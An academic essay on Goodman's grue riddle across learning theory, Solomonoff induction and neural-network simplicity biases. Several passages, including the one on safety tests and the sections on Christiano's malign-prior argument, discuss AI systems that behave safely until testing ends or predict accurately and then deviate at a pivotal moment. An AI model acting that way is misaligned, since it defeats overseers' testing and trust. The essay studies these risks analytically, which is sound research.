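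The sequence that defeats T need not look strange. Suppose T starts by predicting green and then predicts that each emerald will have the same colour as the last one. The first emerald is therefore blue, so T predicts blue next, but the second is green, so T predicts green again. The sequence keeps alternating between blue and green, which is an easy pattern to notice.

Putnam added that one can always build a better machine, which learns everything T can learn and also the sequence that defeats T. In Belot's construction, the new machine counts its own mistakes, following T while the count is even and predicting that sequence while it is odd. If either method eventually stops making mistakes, so does the new machine. But we can construct a sequence that defeats the new machine in the same way, so there is no best machine.

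Belot also shows that any predictor, even one that no computer could run, fails on far more sequences than it succeeds on. If a predictor is right about every digit after some point, then the predictor and the digits up to that point determine the whole sequence. The possible finite beginnings can be put in an endless list, so the sequences on which the predictor succeeds can be too, but there are too many infinite sequences to list. Every predictor also has what Belot calls an evil twin, which always predicts the opposite and succeeds on an entirely different set of sequences. The twin of the machine that predicts the last colour will repeat is the one that predicts the colours will alternate.

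A computable machine can still learn every sequence in a suitably restricted set. The computer scientist Jānis Bārzdiņš proved that one machine can do this if and only if some program can list rules for computing all the sequences in the set, possibly along with others, with every listed rule giving an answer at every position. An equivalent condition, roughly, is that a single limit on computation covers all the sequences. Here the no-grue assumption is this limit, which excludes any grue-like rule that exceeds it. The limit seems a more natural restriction than a list of approved predicates, but it does little to exclude grue itself, which takes hardly more computation than green.

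### Finitely many mistakes

More becomes possible if the learner doesn't have to be a computer program. Lu (2023), in *When Is Inductive Inference Possible?*, asks when a learner can be sure of making only finitely many mistakes over an endless series of observations. Nature first fixes a true rule from H, and the learner judges one case at a time, as in online learning. The limit on mistakes may depend on the true rule, but not on the inputs.

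Lu's answer uses the Littlestone dimension of a class, which is the largest number of mistakes that an adversary can force on the best online learner. For 1,000 actions with a single cut-off, the dimension is 9. Lu proves that the learner can achieve its goal if and only if H is a countable union of classes with finite Littlestone dimension. This means that we can arrange the rules of H into a list of classes $H_1, H_2, H_3, \dots$, each with its own finite limit on mistakes. The list may be infinite, with limits that grow without bound.

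The learner runs the best online algorithm for every class on the list and counts the mistakes that each has made so far. On each round it uses the class for which this count plus the class's position on the list is smallest. Suppose the true rule is in $H_k$, whose dimension is $d_k$. The algorithm for $H_k$ never makes more than $d_k$ mistakes, so its score never exceeds $d_k+k$. The learner therefore never uses a class that is further down the list than position $d_k+k$, and it abandons any class whose score has gone above that number. The total number of mistakes is at most

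$$(d_k+k)^2.$$

If the true rule is in the third class and that class has dimension 2, the learner makes at most 25 mistakes.

For the converse, suppose some learner has a finite limit on the number of mistakes it makes on each rule. Let the first class contain the rules with a limit of one mistake, the second those with a limit of two, and so on. Each class has a common limit, so its Littlestone dimension is finite, and together the classes make up H.

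This standard of success divides the classes differently from the VC dimension:

| Rules in the class | VC dimension | Finitely many mistakes, whichever rule is true? |
|---|---|---|
| Yes to exactly one real number | 1 | Yes, at most one |
| A cut-off at any fraction between 0 and 1 | 1 | Yes, but with no common limit |
| A cut-off at any real number between 0 and 1 | 1 | No |
| Finitely many exceptions to h, on the whole numbers | infinite | Yes, but with no common limit |
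| Every possible rule on the whole numbers | infinite | No |

The fourth row is the class with no uniform sample bound. A learner that uses h and memorises exceptions makes one mistake for each exception it meets. Every rule in the class has finitely many exceptions, but there is no upper limit on that number across the class.

Cut-offs at real numbers show the reverse. A learner with random samples quickly narrows down the cut-off, and its error rate falls towards zero. But it never finds the exact point, and new cases keep falling in the shrinking gap where it is unsure, so it never stops making mistakes for good. If the cut-offs were all fractions, the learner could go through a list of them and reach the true one after finitely many mistakes, but no list contains all the real numbers.

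All computable rules fit in one infinite list, with each rule as its own class. Lu's theorem therefore provides a learner that makes only finitely many mistakes on any of them, including grue-like variants and versions with finitely many exceptions. By Putnam's argument, this learner cannot be a computer program. Lu leaves open what a computable learner could achieve. The best-known earlier result of this kind is Solomonoff induction, which considers all programs and gives more weight to shorter ones.

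The theorem still depends on a no-grue assumption, because someone has to put the classes in order. If every rule is a class of its own and the true rule is in position $k$, the learner makes at most $k^2$ mistakes. If "all emeralds are green" is true and comes first, the limit is one mistake. If 999 grue-like hypotheses come before it, the limit is a million. The order therefore acts as a prior, and a learner that starts with the wrong one may predict badly for a very long time. Since nobody knows where the true rule is on the list, nobody can tell from a long run of correct predictions whether the learner has made its last mistake.

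Lu also covers the case where no rule in H is exactly right. If H satisfies the same condition, the learner's regret relative to any given rule in H grows roughly as the square root of the number of rounds, so average regret per round tends to zero. If H violates the condition, average regret can fall arbitrarily slowly.

Steve Hanneke and others have weakened the goal in another way, requiring only that the learner's average error approach zero in the long run. In their research on universal learning, they put no limit on which function is true and instead make assumptions about the sequence of cases. Lu notes that the learners in this work typically rely on nearest neighbours, copying the answers from the most similar cases they have already seen.

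One hypothesis class can serve every problem only if similar cases keep coming back. If the date is a feature, every case is new. The true function may assign labels to dates in any way, so no learner can have a low average error for every function. Learning therefore requires leaving out the date or assuming that it makes little difference, and either is a no-grue assumption. The learner also needs a measure of similarity. Close neighbours may eventually turn up for almost every case, but until they do, this measure determines which old cases' labels the learner copies.

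### The fewest changes of mind

None of these results gives a reason to predict that the next emerald will be green rather than grue. One argument in formal learning theory is meant to give such a reason without first declaring "grue" unnatural. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) presents the argument as a search for the method of forming beliefs that will reach the truth with the fewest changes of mind.

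An emerald is grue(t) if it is among the first t examined and is green, or is examined later and is blue. In one learning problem, either all emeralds are green or, for some number t, all emeralds are grue(t). One learner believes that all emeralds are green until a blue one appears, and then adopts the grue hypothesis that fits. Another learner always adopts grue(n) after seeing n green emeralds, so it expects all the rest to be blue. The first learner reaches the truth in every case, but the second never does if all emeralds are green.

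This rules out projecting grue for ever, but not projecting it for the first million emeralds and then changing to green. In 1999 the philosopher Oliver Schulte therefore added a second goal, minimising changes of mind. The first learner changes its mind at most once. Suppose another learner sees one green emerald and concludes that all emeralds are grue(3). If the fourth emerald is green, the learner must abandon this belief, and if green emeralds keep coming, it must eventually believe that all emeralds are green. A blue one may then appear and force a second change. The same argument applies to any other grue hypothesis. To be sure of changing its mind at most once, a learner that has seen only green emeralds must believe that all are green or have no opinion yet.

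Translating this argument into grue language does not affect it. Take a speaker whose basic words are "grue(3)" and "bleen(3)":

| Hypothesis | In terms of green and blue | In terms of grue(3) and bleen(3) |
|---|---|---|
| All emeralds are green | Green for ever | Three grue, then bleen for ever |
| All emeralds are grue(3) | Three green, then blue for ever | Grue for ever |
| All emeralds are grue(5) | Five green, then blue for ever | Three grue, two bleen, then grue for ever |

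Changing the language changes the descriptions, but each stone still refutes the same hypotheses. A learner that changes its mind at most once in one language therefore changes it at most once in the other. The grue speaker has to agree that, after three grue emeralds, the best conjecture is that the rest will be bleen. This gives the argument an advantage over those based on the length or form of a definition.

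But the result depends on which rival hypotheses we consider. Someone who grew up speaking of grue(3) and bleen(3) would probably have drawn up a different list from the one above. A more natural list for this speaker contains "all emeralds are grue(3)" and, for each number u, "the first u emeralds are grue(3) and the rest are bleen(3)". If u is 3, this is our hypothesis that all emeralds are green. If u is 5, the first three emeralds are green, the next two are blue, and the rest are green.

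On this list, a learner that has seen three green emeralds should not conclude that all are green. If it does and the fourth is blue, it has to change its mind, and if blue ones keep coming, it must eventually believe that all emeralds are grue(3). A later green emerald could then force a second change. A learner that believes from the start that all emeralds are grue(3) changes its mind at most once. This argument has the same form as Schulte's but favours grue. The encyclopedia acknowledges that the result depends on the list, and credits Schulte and David Chart with finding versions of the riddle in which projecting grue leads to the fewest changes of mind.

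Other lists favour neither prediction:

| Hypotheses under consideration | What a learner may believe after three green emeralds |
|---|---|
| All green, or green up to some number and blue afterwards | All emeralds are green |
| All grue(3), or grue(3) up to some number and bleen(3) afterwards | All emeralds are grue(3) |
| Only "all green" and "all grue(3)" | No opinion yet |
| Everything in the first two rows | No opinion yet |

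With only two hypotheses, as in Goodman's original example, the fourth emerald will settle the question, and a learner that waits for it never has to change its mind. But waiting doesn't help a gem dealer who has to predict the fourth emerald's colour. If we combine both speakers' lists to be fair, the learner again has to wait, because believing either general hypothesis after three emeralds could lead to two changes of mind.

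The encyclopedia explains the preference in terms of what evidence can establish. In the first list, a blue emerald after t green ones proves that all emeralds are grue(t), but no finite number of green emeralds proves that all are green, because some grue hypothesis always still fits. The theory therefore gives "all green" a higher simplicity rank, and a theorem states that a learner with the fewest changes of mind adopts a hypothesis only if it ranks highest among those that still fit. The rank depends on the set of rival hypotheses, not on vocabulary. In the second list, "all grue(3)" is the hypothesis that no finite number of observations can prove.

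One can defend the first list by saying that it contains the serious possibilities. I think most people would agree, but they would be relying on what they already believe about emeralds. Their judgement about which possibilities are serious is a no-grue assumption about the hypothesis class.

Minimising changes of mind may also be the wrong goal. Replacing one false hypothesis with another does no obvious harm, so Konstantin Genin and Kevin Kelly proposed counting only regressive changes, in which the learner abandons a true hypothesis for a false one. A learner can project one grue predicate after another while the emeralds are all green without making a regressive change, as long as it never gives up "all green" after adopting it. This milder goal therefore does not exclude projecting grue. Even on the first list, the argument shows only that a learner who starts with green will need at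 most one correction, not that the next emerald is likely to be green.

These arguments also assume that if a general hypothesis is false, someone will eventually observe a counterexample. Lin (2022), in *Modes of Convergence to the Truth*, points out that this is a substantial premise. If a demon always hides a white raven behind the observer, every raven the observer sees is black, but not all ravens are black. No method can reach the truth both in this situation and in the ordinary one where all ravens are black, because the two produce the same observations. Goodman's definition of grue raises the same difficulty because it covers things that nobody will ever examine. Suppose that every emerald anyone ever examines is green and the rest are blue. A learner that believes all emeralds are green will be right about every emerald anyone examines, but its belief is false. The equivalent for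 a safety guarantee would be a kind of harm that occurs only where nobody observes the outcome.

### Guarantees relative to a class

Some people have concluded from the no-free-lunch results that no learning method is better than any other. David Wolpert, who published some of the first such theorems in the 1990s, wrote that all algorithms are equivalent on average. Sterkenburg and Grünwald illustrate the claim with a bowl of oatmeal that may or may not be tasty on each of three mornings. There are eight possible histories and 128 possible learners, counting every way of predicting the next bowl from the previous ones. Every learner makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three, two mistakes in three, and three mistakes in one, so learners that expect the past to continue have the same overall record as those that expect the opposite.

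Wolpert applied this to common methods such as cross-validation, which compares several learners on data held out from training and chooses the one that does best. Anti-cross-validation instead chooses the one that does worst. According to Wolpert, neither method has a better formal justification than the other.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that the "average" depends on a strong, unstated assumption. Treating the eight histories as equally probable rules out learning from the start, as it did with the two emeralds, so all learners do equally well. Wolpert answered that anyone who thinks the world is different has to prove it. But the uniform distribution is also a claim about the world, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald say that Wolpert has not justified it. They also doubt that it makes sense to speak of an objective probability for each possible learning situation.

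A weaker result holds without this assumption. Any method that takes only data as its input does badly in some situation where another method does well, so every such method has an inductive bias. But Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that many standard methods take two inputs, the data and a hypothesis class. One of these, empirical risk minimisation, picks the rule in the class that makes the fewest errors on the examples. If the class has finite VC dimension and there are enough random examples, from any source, the rule it picks will probably do almost as well on new cases as the best rule in the class. Choosing the rule with the most errors on the examples has no such guarantee, so we have a reason to prefer empirical risk minimisation even without assuming that the world is suited to induction.

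This answers Wolpert but not Armstrong's suspicion about H. In *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, Sterkenburg accepts that the justification is relative to the class and that no class has an absolute justification. The arithmetic example from the first section shows how much this can matter. Suppose the true rule is $f_1(x)=x$, but the designers have chosen the class of rules of the form $x^3-4x^2+a_1x+a_0$. The difference between any of these rules and $f_1$ is a cubic, which can be zero for at most three of the 19 inputs. So even the best rule in the class is wrong on at least 16 inputs, and a learner can satisfy the guarantee while doing no better than that rule.

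If the examples are a random sample of all 19 numbers, the designers will soon notice the problem, because no rule in their class will fit. But if the examples cover only the inputs 4, 8 and 11, $f_2$ fits perfectly however many times the designers repeat them.

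## Whether a preference for simple hypotheses is enough

A designer can keep grue-like rules in the hypothesis class and give them little weight, rather than exclude them. This is the most common defence against Goodman's riddle. The longer a hypothesis takes to describe, the less weight it gets. A learner that has seen only green emeralds then predicts that the next one will be green, but it can revise its predictions if a blue one turns up.

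In the arithmetic example, a straight line has two coefficients and a cubic has four. Suppose the learner divides a rule's weight by 19 for each coefficient, because a coefficient can take 19 values. Then $f_1(x)=x$ has $19^2=361$ times the weight of $f_2$. Eighteen cubics pass through the three observed points, but together they have only about 5% of the total weight on rules that fit those points. The learner is therefore about 95% confident that the rule returns 0 for 0. If the rule returns 9 instead, the learner switches to $f_2$.

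### Weighting programs by length

In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff and Andrei Kolmogorov extended this idea from polynomials to everything a computer can produce. They relied on the notion of a universal computer U, which can imitate any other computer if we put a suitable translation program in front of the input. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x is the length, in bits, of the shortest program p that makes U print x:

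$$K(x)=\min\{\ell(p): U(p)=x\}.$$

A string of a million zeros has a short program, and so do the first million binary digits of π, but the simplest way to describe a thousand coin tosses seems to be to list them (Müller, 2019, *Law without law*).

Solomonoff turned lengths into probabilities. Imagine someone who writes a program by tossing a coin for each bit. A particular program of $\ell$ bits then comes up with probability $2^{-\ell}$. Solomonoff's prior for x is the chance of getting a program whose output begins with x:

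$$M(x)=\sum_{p\,:\,U(p)\text{ begins with }x}2^{-\ell(p)}.$$

Short programs contribute most of this sum, so $M(x)$ is roughly $2^{-K(x)}$. The learner predicts the next digit by comparing $M$ for the possible continuations of $x$.

The prior comes with a strong guarantee. Suppose a program of K bits produces the true sequence. However many digits the learner has seen, M gives them a probability of at least $2^{-K}$, because that program alone contributes this much. We also get a lower bound on this probability's factors, since it is at most the product of the learner's successive predictions. If $p_t$ is the probability that the learner gave to the digit that actually came at step t, then $1-p_t\le-\ln p_t$, and therefore

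$$\sum_t(1-p_t)\le K\ln 2\approx 0.69K.$$

If the true program has 100 bits, the probabilities that the learner withholds from the correct digits add up to at most about 69, however long the sequence is. The guarantee also holds in a world where emeralds are grue, though the limit rises to about 78 if the grue program has 112 bits.

No computer can make these predictions exactly, because one that did would eventually learn every computable sequence, which Putnam showed is impossible for a computer. Practical methods only approximate them, for instance with data compression. Researchers have also measured a preference for simple functions in neural networks.

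### What a switch date costs

A program that prints "green" until t and "blue" afterwards has to contain t in some form, while one that always prints "green" needs no date. Picking one date out of 4,096 takes 12 bits, since $2^{12}=4{,}096$. If the two programs are otherwise equally long, the prior odds are 4,096 to 1 for green. No observation before t can change these odds, as with any grue-like rival.

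But there are 4,096 possible dates. If each grue hypothesis has 1/4,096 of green's weight, together they weigh as much as green. Before seeing any emeralds, the learner therefore gives a switch at some point the same probability as no switch. Observations help because each date that passes without a switch eliminates a hypothesis. Once half the dates have passed, the odds against a later switch are 2 to 1, although green is still favoured over each remaining grue hypothesis by 4,096 to 1.

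A prior that spends more bits on later dates can cover an endless supply of emeralds. Give "always green" a weight of 1/2, and give a switch to blue at emerald k a weight of

$$\frac12\times\frac{1}{k(k+1)}.$$

Since $\frac{1}{k(k+1)}=\frac1k-\frac{1}{k+1}$, the terms cancel when we add them up, and all the switches together have a weight of 1/2. After 99 green emeralds, only switches at emerald 100 or later survive. By the same cancellation, their combined weight is $\frac12\times\frac1{100}$, so

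$$P(\text{any later switch}\mid 99\text{ green})=\frac{\frac12\times\frac1{100}}{\frac12+\frac12\times\frac1{100}}=\frac1{101}\approx 1\%.$$

| Green emeralds seen | Probability of any later switch | Probability that the next emerald is blue |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 9 | 1/11 | 1/121 |
| 99 | 1/101 | 1/10,201 |
| 999 | 1/1,001 | 1/1,002,001 |

The odds favoring "always green" over a switch at emerald 1,000 stay at about a million to 1 throughout the first 999 observations. The learner becomes more confident that there will be no switch only because it keeps ruling out earlier switches.

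Laplace's formula is more cautious. After 99 green emeralds, it gives a probability of 1/101 that the next one is blue. It also gives zero probability to the hypothesis that every emerald in an endless supply is green, and no evidence can raise this. In *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, Hutter lists this zero probability among the problems for which he recommends Solomonoff's theory. That theory gives "always green" a positive starting weight because it has a short program.

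However, Solomonoff's prior gives some switch dates more weight than their neighbours. A switch at emerald 1,000,000 gets more weight than one at emerald 837,512 because it is easier to describe. Hutter reports a related result, that the prior occasionally predicts poorly at positions with simple descriptions. The easy proof relies on a technical defect of the prior, but he conjectures that the effect is real.

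This matters for safety tests because the end of testing may be easy to describe. If a system's inputs include a reliable sign that testing is over, the hypothesis "behaves safely until testing ends" doesn't need to specify a date. If referring to that sign takes only three extra bits, the odds in favour of "always behaves safely" are 8 to 1, and successful tests will not improve them because both hypotheses predict success.

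### A computer with grue built in

As with the gruesome prior for two emeralds, a grue speaker can use the same method with the colour words swapped. If "grue" means green for the first 99 emeralds and blue for the rest, then after 99 green emeralds the speaker assigns a probability of 1/10,201 to the next one being green, the same probability that the other learner assigns to blue.

Defenders of description length usually answer with the invariance theorem. For any two universal computers U and V, there is a constant c such that, for every string x,

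$$|K_U(x)-K_V(x)|\le c.$$

To prove this, we turn any program for V into a program for U by putting a V-to-U translator in front of it, which adds the same number of bits whatever x is. Translation in the other direction works the same way, and c is the length of the longer translator. So each computer's prior for x is at least a fixed fraction of the other's.

The constant depends on the two computers but not on x, and no upper limit on it holds for every pair. Suppose that "all green" takes 20 bits on U and "all grue" takes 32. Let V be a computer that reads the first bit of its input. If the bit is 0, V prints the grue sequence; otherwise, it runs U on the rest of the input. V is universal because it can do everything U can with one extra bit of input.

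| | On U | On V |
|---|---|---|
| Length of "all green" | 20 bits | 21 bits |
| Length of "all grue" | 32 bits | 1 bit |
| Odds until t | 4,096 to 1 for green | about a million to 1 for grue |

The constant for these two sequences is only 31 bits, but that is enough to reverse their ranking. Such a computer exists for any finite set of observations and any computable continuation, so no amount of data collected before t can rule it out, as the no-free-lunch results would lead us to expect.

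The theorem does limit mistakes in the long run. A single green emerald after t rules out the built-in program, and V's predictions then match U's. A worse computer could cause more mistakes, but only if the true sequence takes more bits to describe on it. By the bound above, a learner that confidently makes a million wrong predictions must be using a computer on which the true sequence takes more than 1.4 million bits to describe.

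A learner that acts on its predictions may never get that correction. Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter's *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) shows this for AIXI, Hutter's mathematical model of an agent that uses a version of Solomonoff's prior to predict the results of its actions and chooses those with the highest expected reward. For some universal computers, the agent starts out nearly certain that departing from a particular course of behaviour will end all its rewards forever. As long as that behaviour brings some reward, the agent keeps to it and never learns that this grue-like belief about an untried action was false. The paper concludes that claims about AIXI's optimality are relative to the choice of computer.

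### Natural computers and larger problems

The obvious response is to exclude computers like V as unnatural. Hutter argued in 2007 that Solomonoff's theory overcomes several classical problems, including grue, but in his 2009 survey he thought the arguments were probably not yet enough to convince other scientists. There he called identifying natural universal computers the most important open problem in the theory of induction, and probably the hardest. He suggested listing desirable properties and looking for computers that have all of them.

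Such a list probably still raises Goodman's question, because our own computers would look contrived to grue speakers, just as V does to us. Favouring the kinds of computer that engineers already use is sensible, but it is Goodman's entrenchment applied to computers instead of words.

Müller, a physicist, says that there is no correct computer and no clever way to average over all of them, and connects this to Goodman's riddle. His own theory uses Solomonoff's probabilities for what an observer will see next. One has to choose a computer and keep to it, but a suitable choice can give the next digit almost any probability. Müller counts as predictions only statements that hold for every universal computer, and these are mainly about the long run. For instance, he shows that observers will eventually seem to live in a world with simple, computable laws of chance.

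He compares this to quantum theory, which gives probabilities for where a photon will go but does not determine where it goes. His theory leaves even the probabilities open. This is consistent, but it gives a gem dealer no reason to expect the next emerald to be green.

Aaronson, in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, asks how description length grows with the size of a problem. A grue speaker who needs the word "green" can define it once and reuse the definition. This adds at most a fixed amount to the length of each hypothesis, which matters less as hypotheses get longer. He therefore calls grue a "small-n effect". The exception is a language that can't express something concisely. Newton's mechanics might look as complicated as Ptolemy's epicycles to someone who doesn't know about differential equations, because they would need a huge table of solutions to use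 it.

The argument works well for the number of examples a learner needs. For a finite class, a sufficient number of random examples to bring the error rate below $\varepsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$ is

$$\frac1\varepsilon\ln\frac{|H|}{\delta}.$$

If each hypothesis takes n bits, the class has up to $2^n$ members, and each extra bit requires $\frac{\ln 2}{\varepsilon}$ more examples, or about 69 at an error rate of 1%. A 12-bit definition of "green" therefore adds about 830 examples. That is a large increase when hypotheses take 20 bits, but negligible when they take a million bits and learning already requires 69 million examples.

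But Bayesian odds depend on the difference between two lengths, not on their ratio. If one surviving hypothesis is 12 bits longer than another, the odds favour the shorter one by 4,096 to 1, whether the hypotheses are about 20 bits long or about a million. So changing the vocabulary can still change which of two hypotheses a learner follows after t, however large the problem. Aaronson accepts that vocabulary could matter for predicting the colour of emeralds. He thinks the question of why "green" fits the world is mostly about the world, and he doesn't expect an analysis of language to answer it.

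### Counting only what instruments can measure

Scorzato (2025), in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction*, calls the dependence on language fatal for anyone who wants to choose theories by their Kolmogorov complexity. He illustrates this by showing that any theory can be made to look simple. If we define a symbol Ξ so that all the theory's laws hold exactly when Ξ = 0, the whole theory has a single short assumption, Ξ = 0.

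His solution is to restrict what counts as a reformulation. Two versions of a theory are equivalent only if they are logically equivalent and the same things can be measured in both with the same precision. A theory's complexity is the length of its shortest equivalent version in any language, and each version must list the quantities it treats as directly measurable. Scientists should reject a theory if a rival is simpler and no less accurate, or more accurate and no more complex.

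The restriction needs a test for what counts as a direct measurement. Scorzato requires a single direct measurement to give a central value and a convex range of error, meaning one that includes every value between any two of its points. A single thermometer reading can be 20 ± 1 degrees, but not "either 20 ± 1 or 30 ± 1".

"Grue" fails this test near t. Suppose someone first sees a stone at about time t, and their clock could be a minute fast or slow. The colour reading is green. In terms of colour and time, the range of error is a single box containing green stones first seen within a minute of t. In terms of grue and time, it splits in two, because the stone is grue if the true time is before t and bleen if it is after. A single convex box would have to include cases that the measurement has excluded, such as a bleen stone seen before t, or leave out cases that are still possible. Either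 way, the grue version is less accurate, so it is not equivalent to the original.

A similar problem arises long after t. Given a pile of green emeralds with no record of when anyone first saw them, we can tell that they are green but not whether they are grue.

A grue speaker might propose building an instrument that measures grue directly. Scorzato answers that people can choose which concepts to treat as basic but not what they can measure. An accurate grue detector with convex errors would require new laws of physics and a new measurable quantity. The grue theory would still need the ordinary quantities, because some objects stay green after t, so it would need more symbols than the green theory.

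Scorzato also applies the idea to history, using a satirical conspiracy theory that the German city of Bielefeld does not exist. The theory assumes that people seldom lie, except those who claim to have lived in Bielefeld, who always do. Its supporters could hide the exception by defining "Ξ-people" as those who do not claim to have lived in Bielefeld, and saying that Ξ-people seldom lie. But using this concept throughout science without losing accuracy would require every survey, on any subject, to record whether each respondent claimed to have lived in Bielefeld.

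Scorzato points out that convexity alone would not be enough, because a crude law with a long list of exceptions can be stated using only ordinary measurable quantities. He relies on the length requirement to exclude such theories. Together, the two requirements improve on counting symbols because they tie the choice of language to checkable facts about instruments. Armstrong's measure used the same kind of fact, that a camera responds to a stone's colour whatever the date.

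The proposal is weaker when the data are exact. A computer program receives the date as a string of digits, with no range of error. A single point is convex in any vocabulary, so a dated input doesn't split into separate parts in either one. Both vocabularies then seem to pass Scorzato's test equally well, and "all emeralds are grue" is as short as "all emeralds are green". He could reply that every physical clock has some error, but a learning system receives only the digits.

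The measure also probably depends on language to some extent. Suppose a theory's only measurable quantities are colour and time. In this theory, an emerald's colour is a function F of the time when someone first examined it, and F switches from green to blue at t. The rule about measurements does not apply to F, because F is a mathematical function. Scorzato counts the mathematics a theory needs among its assumptions, so defining F adds to the theory's length, but how much it adds seems to depend on which mathematical notation one starts with.

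Scorzato aims to describe which theories scientists accept, not to give a reason to expect green emeralds. He says that only a clear scientific consensus that contradicts his rule would count as a counterexample, and that he knows of none. He thinks that asking for evidence that the chosen theories will predict well leads back to Hume's problem. But anyone who needs a guarantee about a system's future behaviour has to face that problem.

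### Programs that deviate on purpose

So far, a grue-like hypothesis has needed extra bits to specify its switch date. In 2016 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described programs that might not need these bits because something inside them chooses the date. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* summarises the argument. Very few bits are enough to specify a universe with simple laws, and such a universe can still produce complex results, as in Conway's Game of Life, where the cells of a grid switch on and off by fixed rules. Intelligent beings may well appear in some of the universes that these programs simulate. If they realise that someone outside is using their universe to make predictions, they have an incentive to influence those predictions.

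The beings would do best to output accurate predictions until the outsider relied on them, and then a false one when it would most serve their aims. Their predictions would follow a grue-like hypothesis, and they would choose t to fall on a pivotal decision.

Christiano's case also depends on how long the honest explanation is. To predict what a camera will record, a program must specify the laws of physics, where in the universe the camera is, and how to read its data. He thought this description was long enough that a shorter one could exist. In the comments on *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*, he adds that the beings could use fewer resources by acting with a probability of only 1%, which would add about 7 bits to the description length. They could also send signals in many ways at once, for example with vast structures or extreme physical experiments. He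 expects far more of the possible rules for reading data out of a universe to pick up such a signal than to pick up one particular camera.

Michael Cohen objected in the same discussion that the beings cannot find out how their universe produces its output, since the output has no effect on anything inside it. In his example, they know that a computer has 80 output instructions, each with three possible settings. That leaves $3^{80}$ possibilities, and intelligence doesn't help them guess. Christiano replied that the beings can ignore most output rules, because nobody could control those, and can influence many of the others at once.

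The published reply concerns systems that learn to imitate people. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, focus on how the beings would come to produce the right data. The beings do not know which data the learner is trying to predict. According to Christiano, they would pick at random from worlds that are important and open to manipulation, and some of them would happen to pick ours. But a learner could then leave the beings out and suppose that its data come directly from such a random choice. Cohen and Hutter compare three explanations of a set of human actions:

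| Explanation | What it has to specify |
|---|---|
| Ordinary physics | How Earth works, and where on Earth the data come from |
| Direct random choice | What makes a world important and exploitable, which such world is Earth, and where on Earth the data come from |
| Intelligent beings | Simulated beings who temporarily broadcast a sample from such worlds, which such world is Earth, and where on Earth the data come from |

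Locating the data takes the same number of bits in every row, so it gives the beings no advantage. Cohen and Hutter claim that defining important and exploitable worlds directly takes far fewer bits than specifying beings who choose among them. If the difference were 20 bits, the beings would have about a millionth of the weight of the direct choice, which includes no deliberate mistakes. Cohen and Hutter also doubt that intelligent beings would try this, since it takes a lot of resources and they could never check whether it had worked.

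They add that if the beings really were the simpler explanation, we should believe that something similar is behind our own experience. *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* describes a related objection its writer once made to Christiano, that if a sound prior takes the possibility seriously, we should too, and then it is not really an attack. The writer later changed their mind to some extent. According to Cohen and Hutter, Christiano considers the argument only possibly correct for the AI systems that people will end up building.

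Cohen and Hutter are right that a hypothesis containing the beings must include the bits needed to locate the data, as every other hypothesis must. Their other main claim is harder to assess. "Important and exploitable" is a short phrase in English, but a program would have to define it from scratch, whereas a program with simple laws might produce beings who work out which worlds matter. Both sides estimate the programs' lengths by argument, without writing the programs, and the lengths depend on the choice of computer. Observation cannot settle the question before the beings deviate from accurate prediction.

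## What trained networks project

Nobody has written Christiano's programs, so both sides can only estimate their lengths. But researchers can measure which functions a neural network favours. A network computes its output from its input using many adjustable weights. Engineers set the weights to random values, then train the network by changing them in small steps that reduce its errors on the examples. We can estimate the network's prior over functions by drawing random weights many times and recording which function the network computes each time.

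### Networks before training

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, did this for functions that take seven yes-or-no inputs and return one yes-or-no answer. There are 128 possible inputs and therefore $2^{128}$ functions. To measure a function's complexity K, they wrote down its 128 answers in a fixed order and calculated how well the string compresses. In 100 million draws, the probability of any one function fell roughly as $2^{-K}$. But the number of functions with complexity K grows as $2^K$, which cancelled this effect, so the network computed simple functions as a group about as often as complex ones.

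A second version of the network started with larger random weights. It also favoured simple functions, giving the simplest about $10^{25}$ times the average probability. But there are so many complex functions that it still usually computed one of them. Mingard and colleagues then trained both versions on 64 inputs until they made no errors, and tested them on the other 64. When the true function was simple, the second version did much worse than the first. A learner that chose at random among the 18 quintillion functions that fit the training cases did no better than chance.

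These results are good evidence about held-out cases from the same pool, but weaker evidence about grue. Suppose the first of the seven inputs encodes whether t has passed. The rule "always green" then gives 128 zeros, and "green before t and blue afterwards" gives 64 zeros followed by 64 ones. Both strings compress very well, so a preference for compressible strings does little to distinguish the two rules if all the training cases come from before t.

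Language models show a similar preference. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, generated number sequences from short formulas and measured the probability that versions of GPT-3 gave to each sequence. The formulas could use addition, multiplication, integer division, the number 2 and the position i, counted from 0, so $(2+i)\times i$ gives 0, 3, 8, 15. The probability fell exponentially as the shortest formula for a sequence got longer, and larger versions of GPT-3 gave simple sequences more probability than smaller ones did.

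We can write a grue-like sequence in this language. With // for division without remainder, the formula

$$i + i\,//\,(2\times2\times2)$$

gives the same numbers as the formula $i$ up to 7, and then jumps to 9. It takes nine symbols instead of one, so a model with the measured preference would probably continue with 8. But Goldblum and colleagues averaged over all sequences of a given complexity and did not compare pairs that agree up to some point. GPT-3 had also read a great deal of human writing, so its preference may partly reflect what Goodman called entrenchment.

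Their second experiment avoids this problem by using untrained copies of GPT-2, an earlier model. Each copy generated a sequence of ten tokens, with two tokens to choose from. Here, a sequence's complexity is the length of the shortest pattern that produces it by repetition, so 0000000000 has complexity 1 and 0101010101 has complexity 2. The untrained networks produced simple sequences exponentially more often than complex ones, and the bias toward simple sequences was even stronger in trained networks.

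By this measure, 0000011111 has the maximum complexity of 10. A grue speaker whose words switch after the fifth position would describe it as the same token ten times. The network has neither vocabulary, but it tends to repeat the token, presumably because its design represents a token in much the same way at every position. If so, its designers made a no-grue assumption about the features before training began.

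Goldblum and colleagues also found that the preference is useful outside the field for which engineers designed a network. They turned tables about airline delays and advertising clicks into images, with one pixel for each column, and trained a network designed for photographs on them. It predicted well, and a bound based on the network's compressed size explained most of its accuracy. If K is that size in bits and n the number of examples, then with probability $1-\delta$

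$$\text{error on new cases}\le\text{error on the examples}+\sqrt{\frac{K\ln2+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

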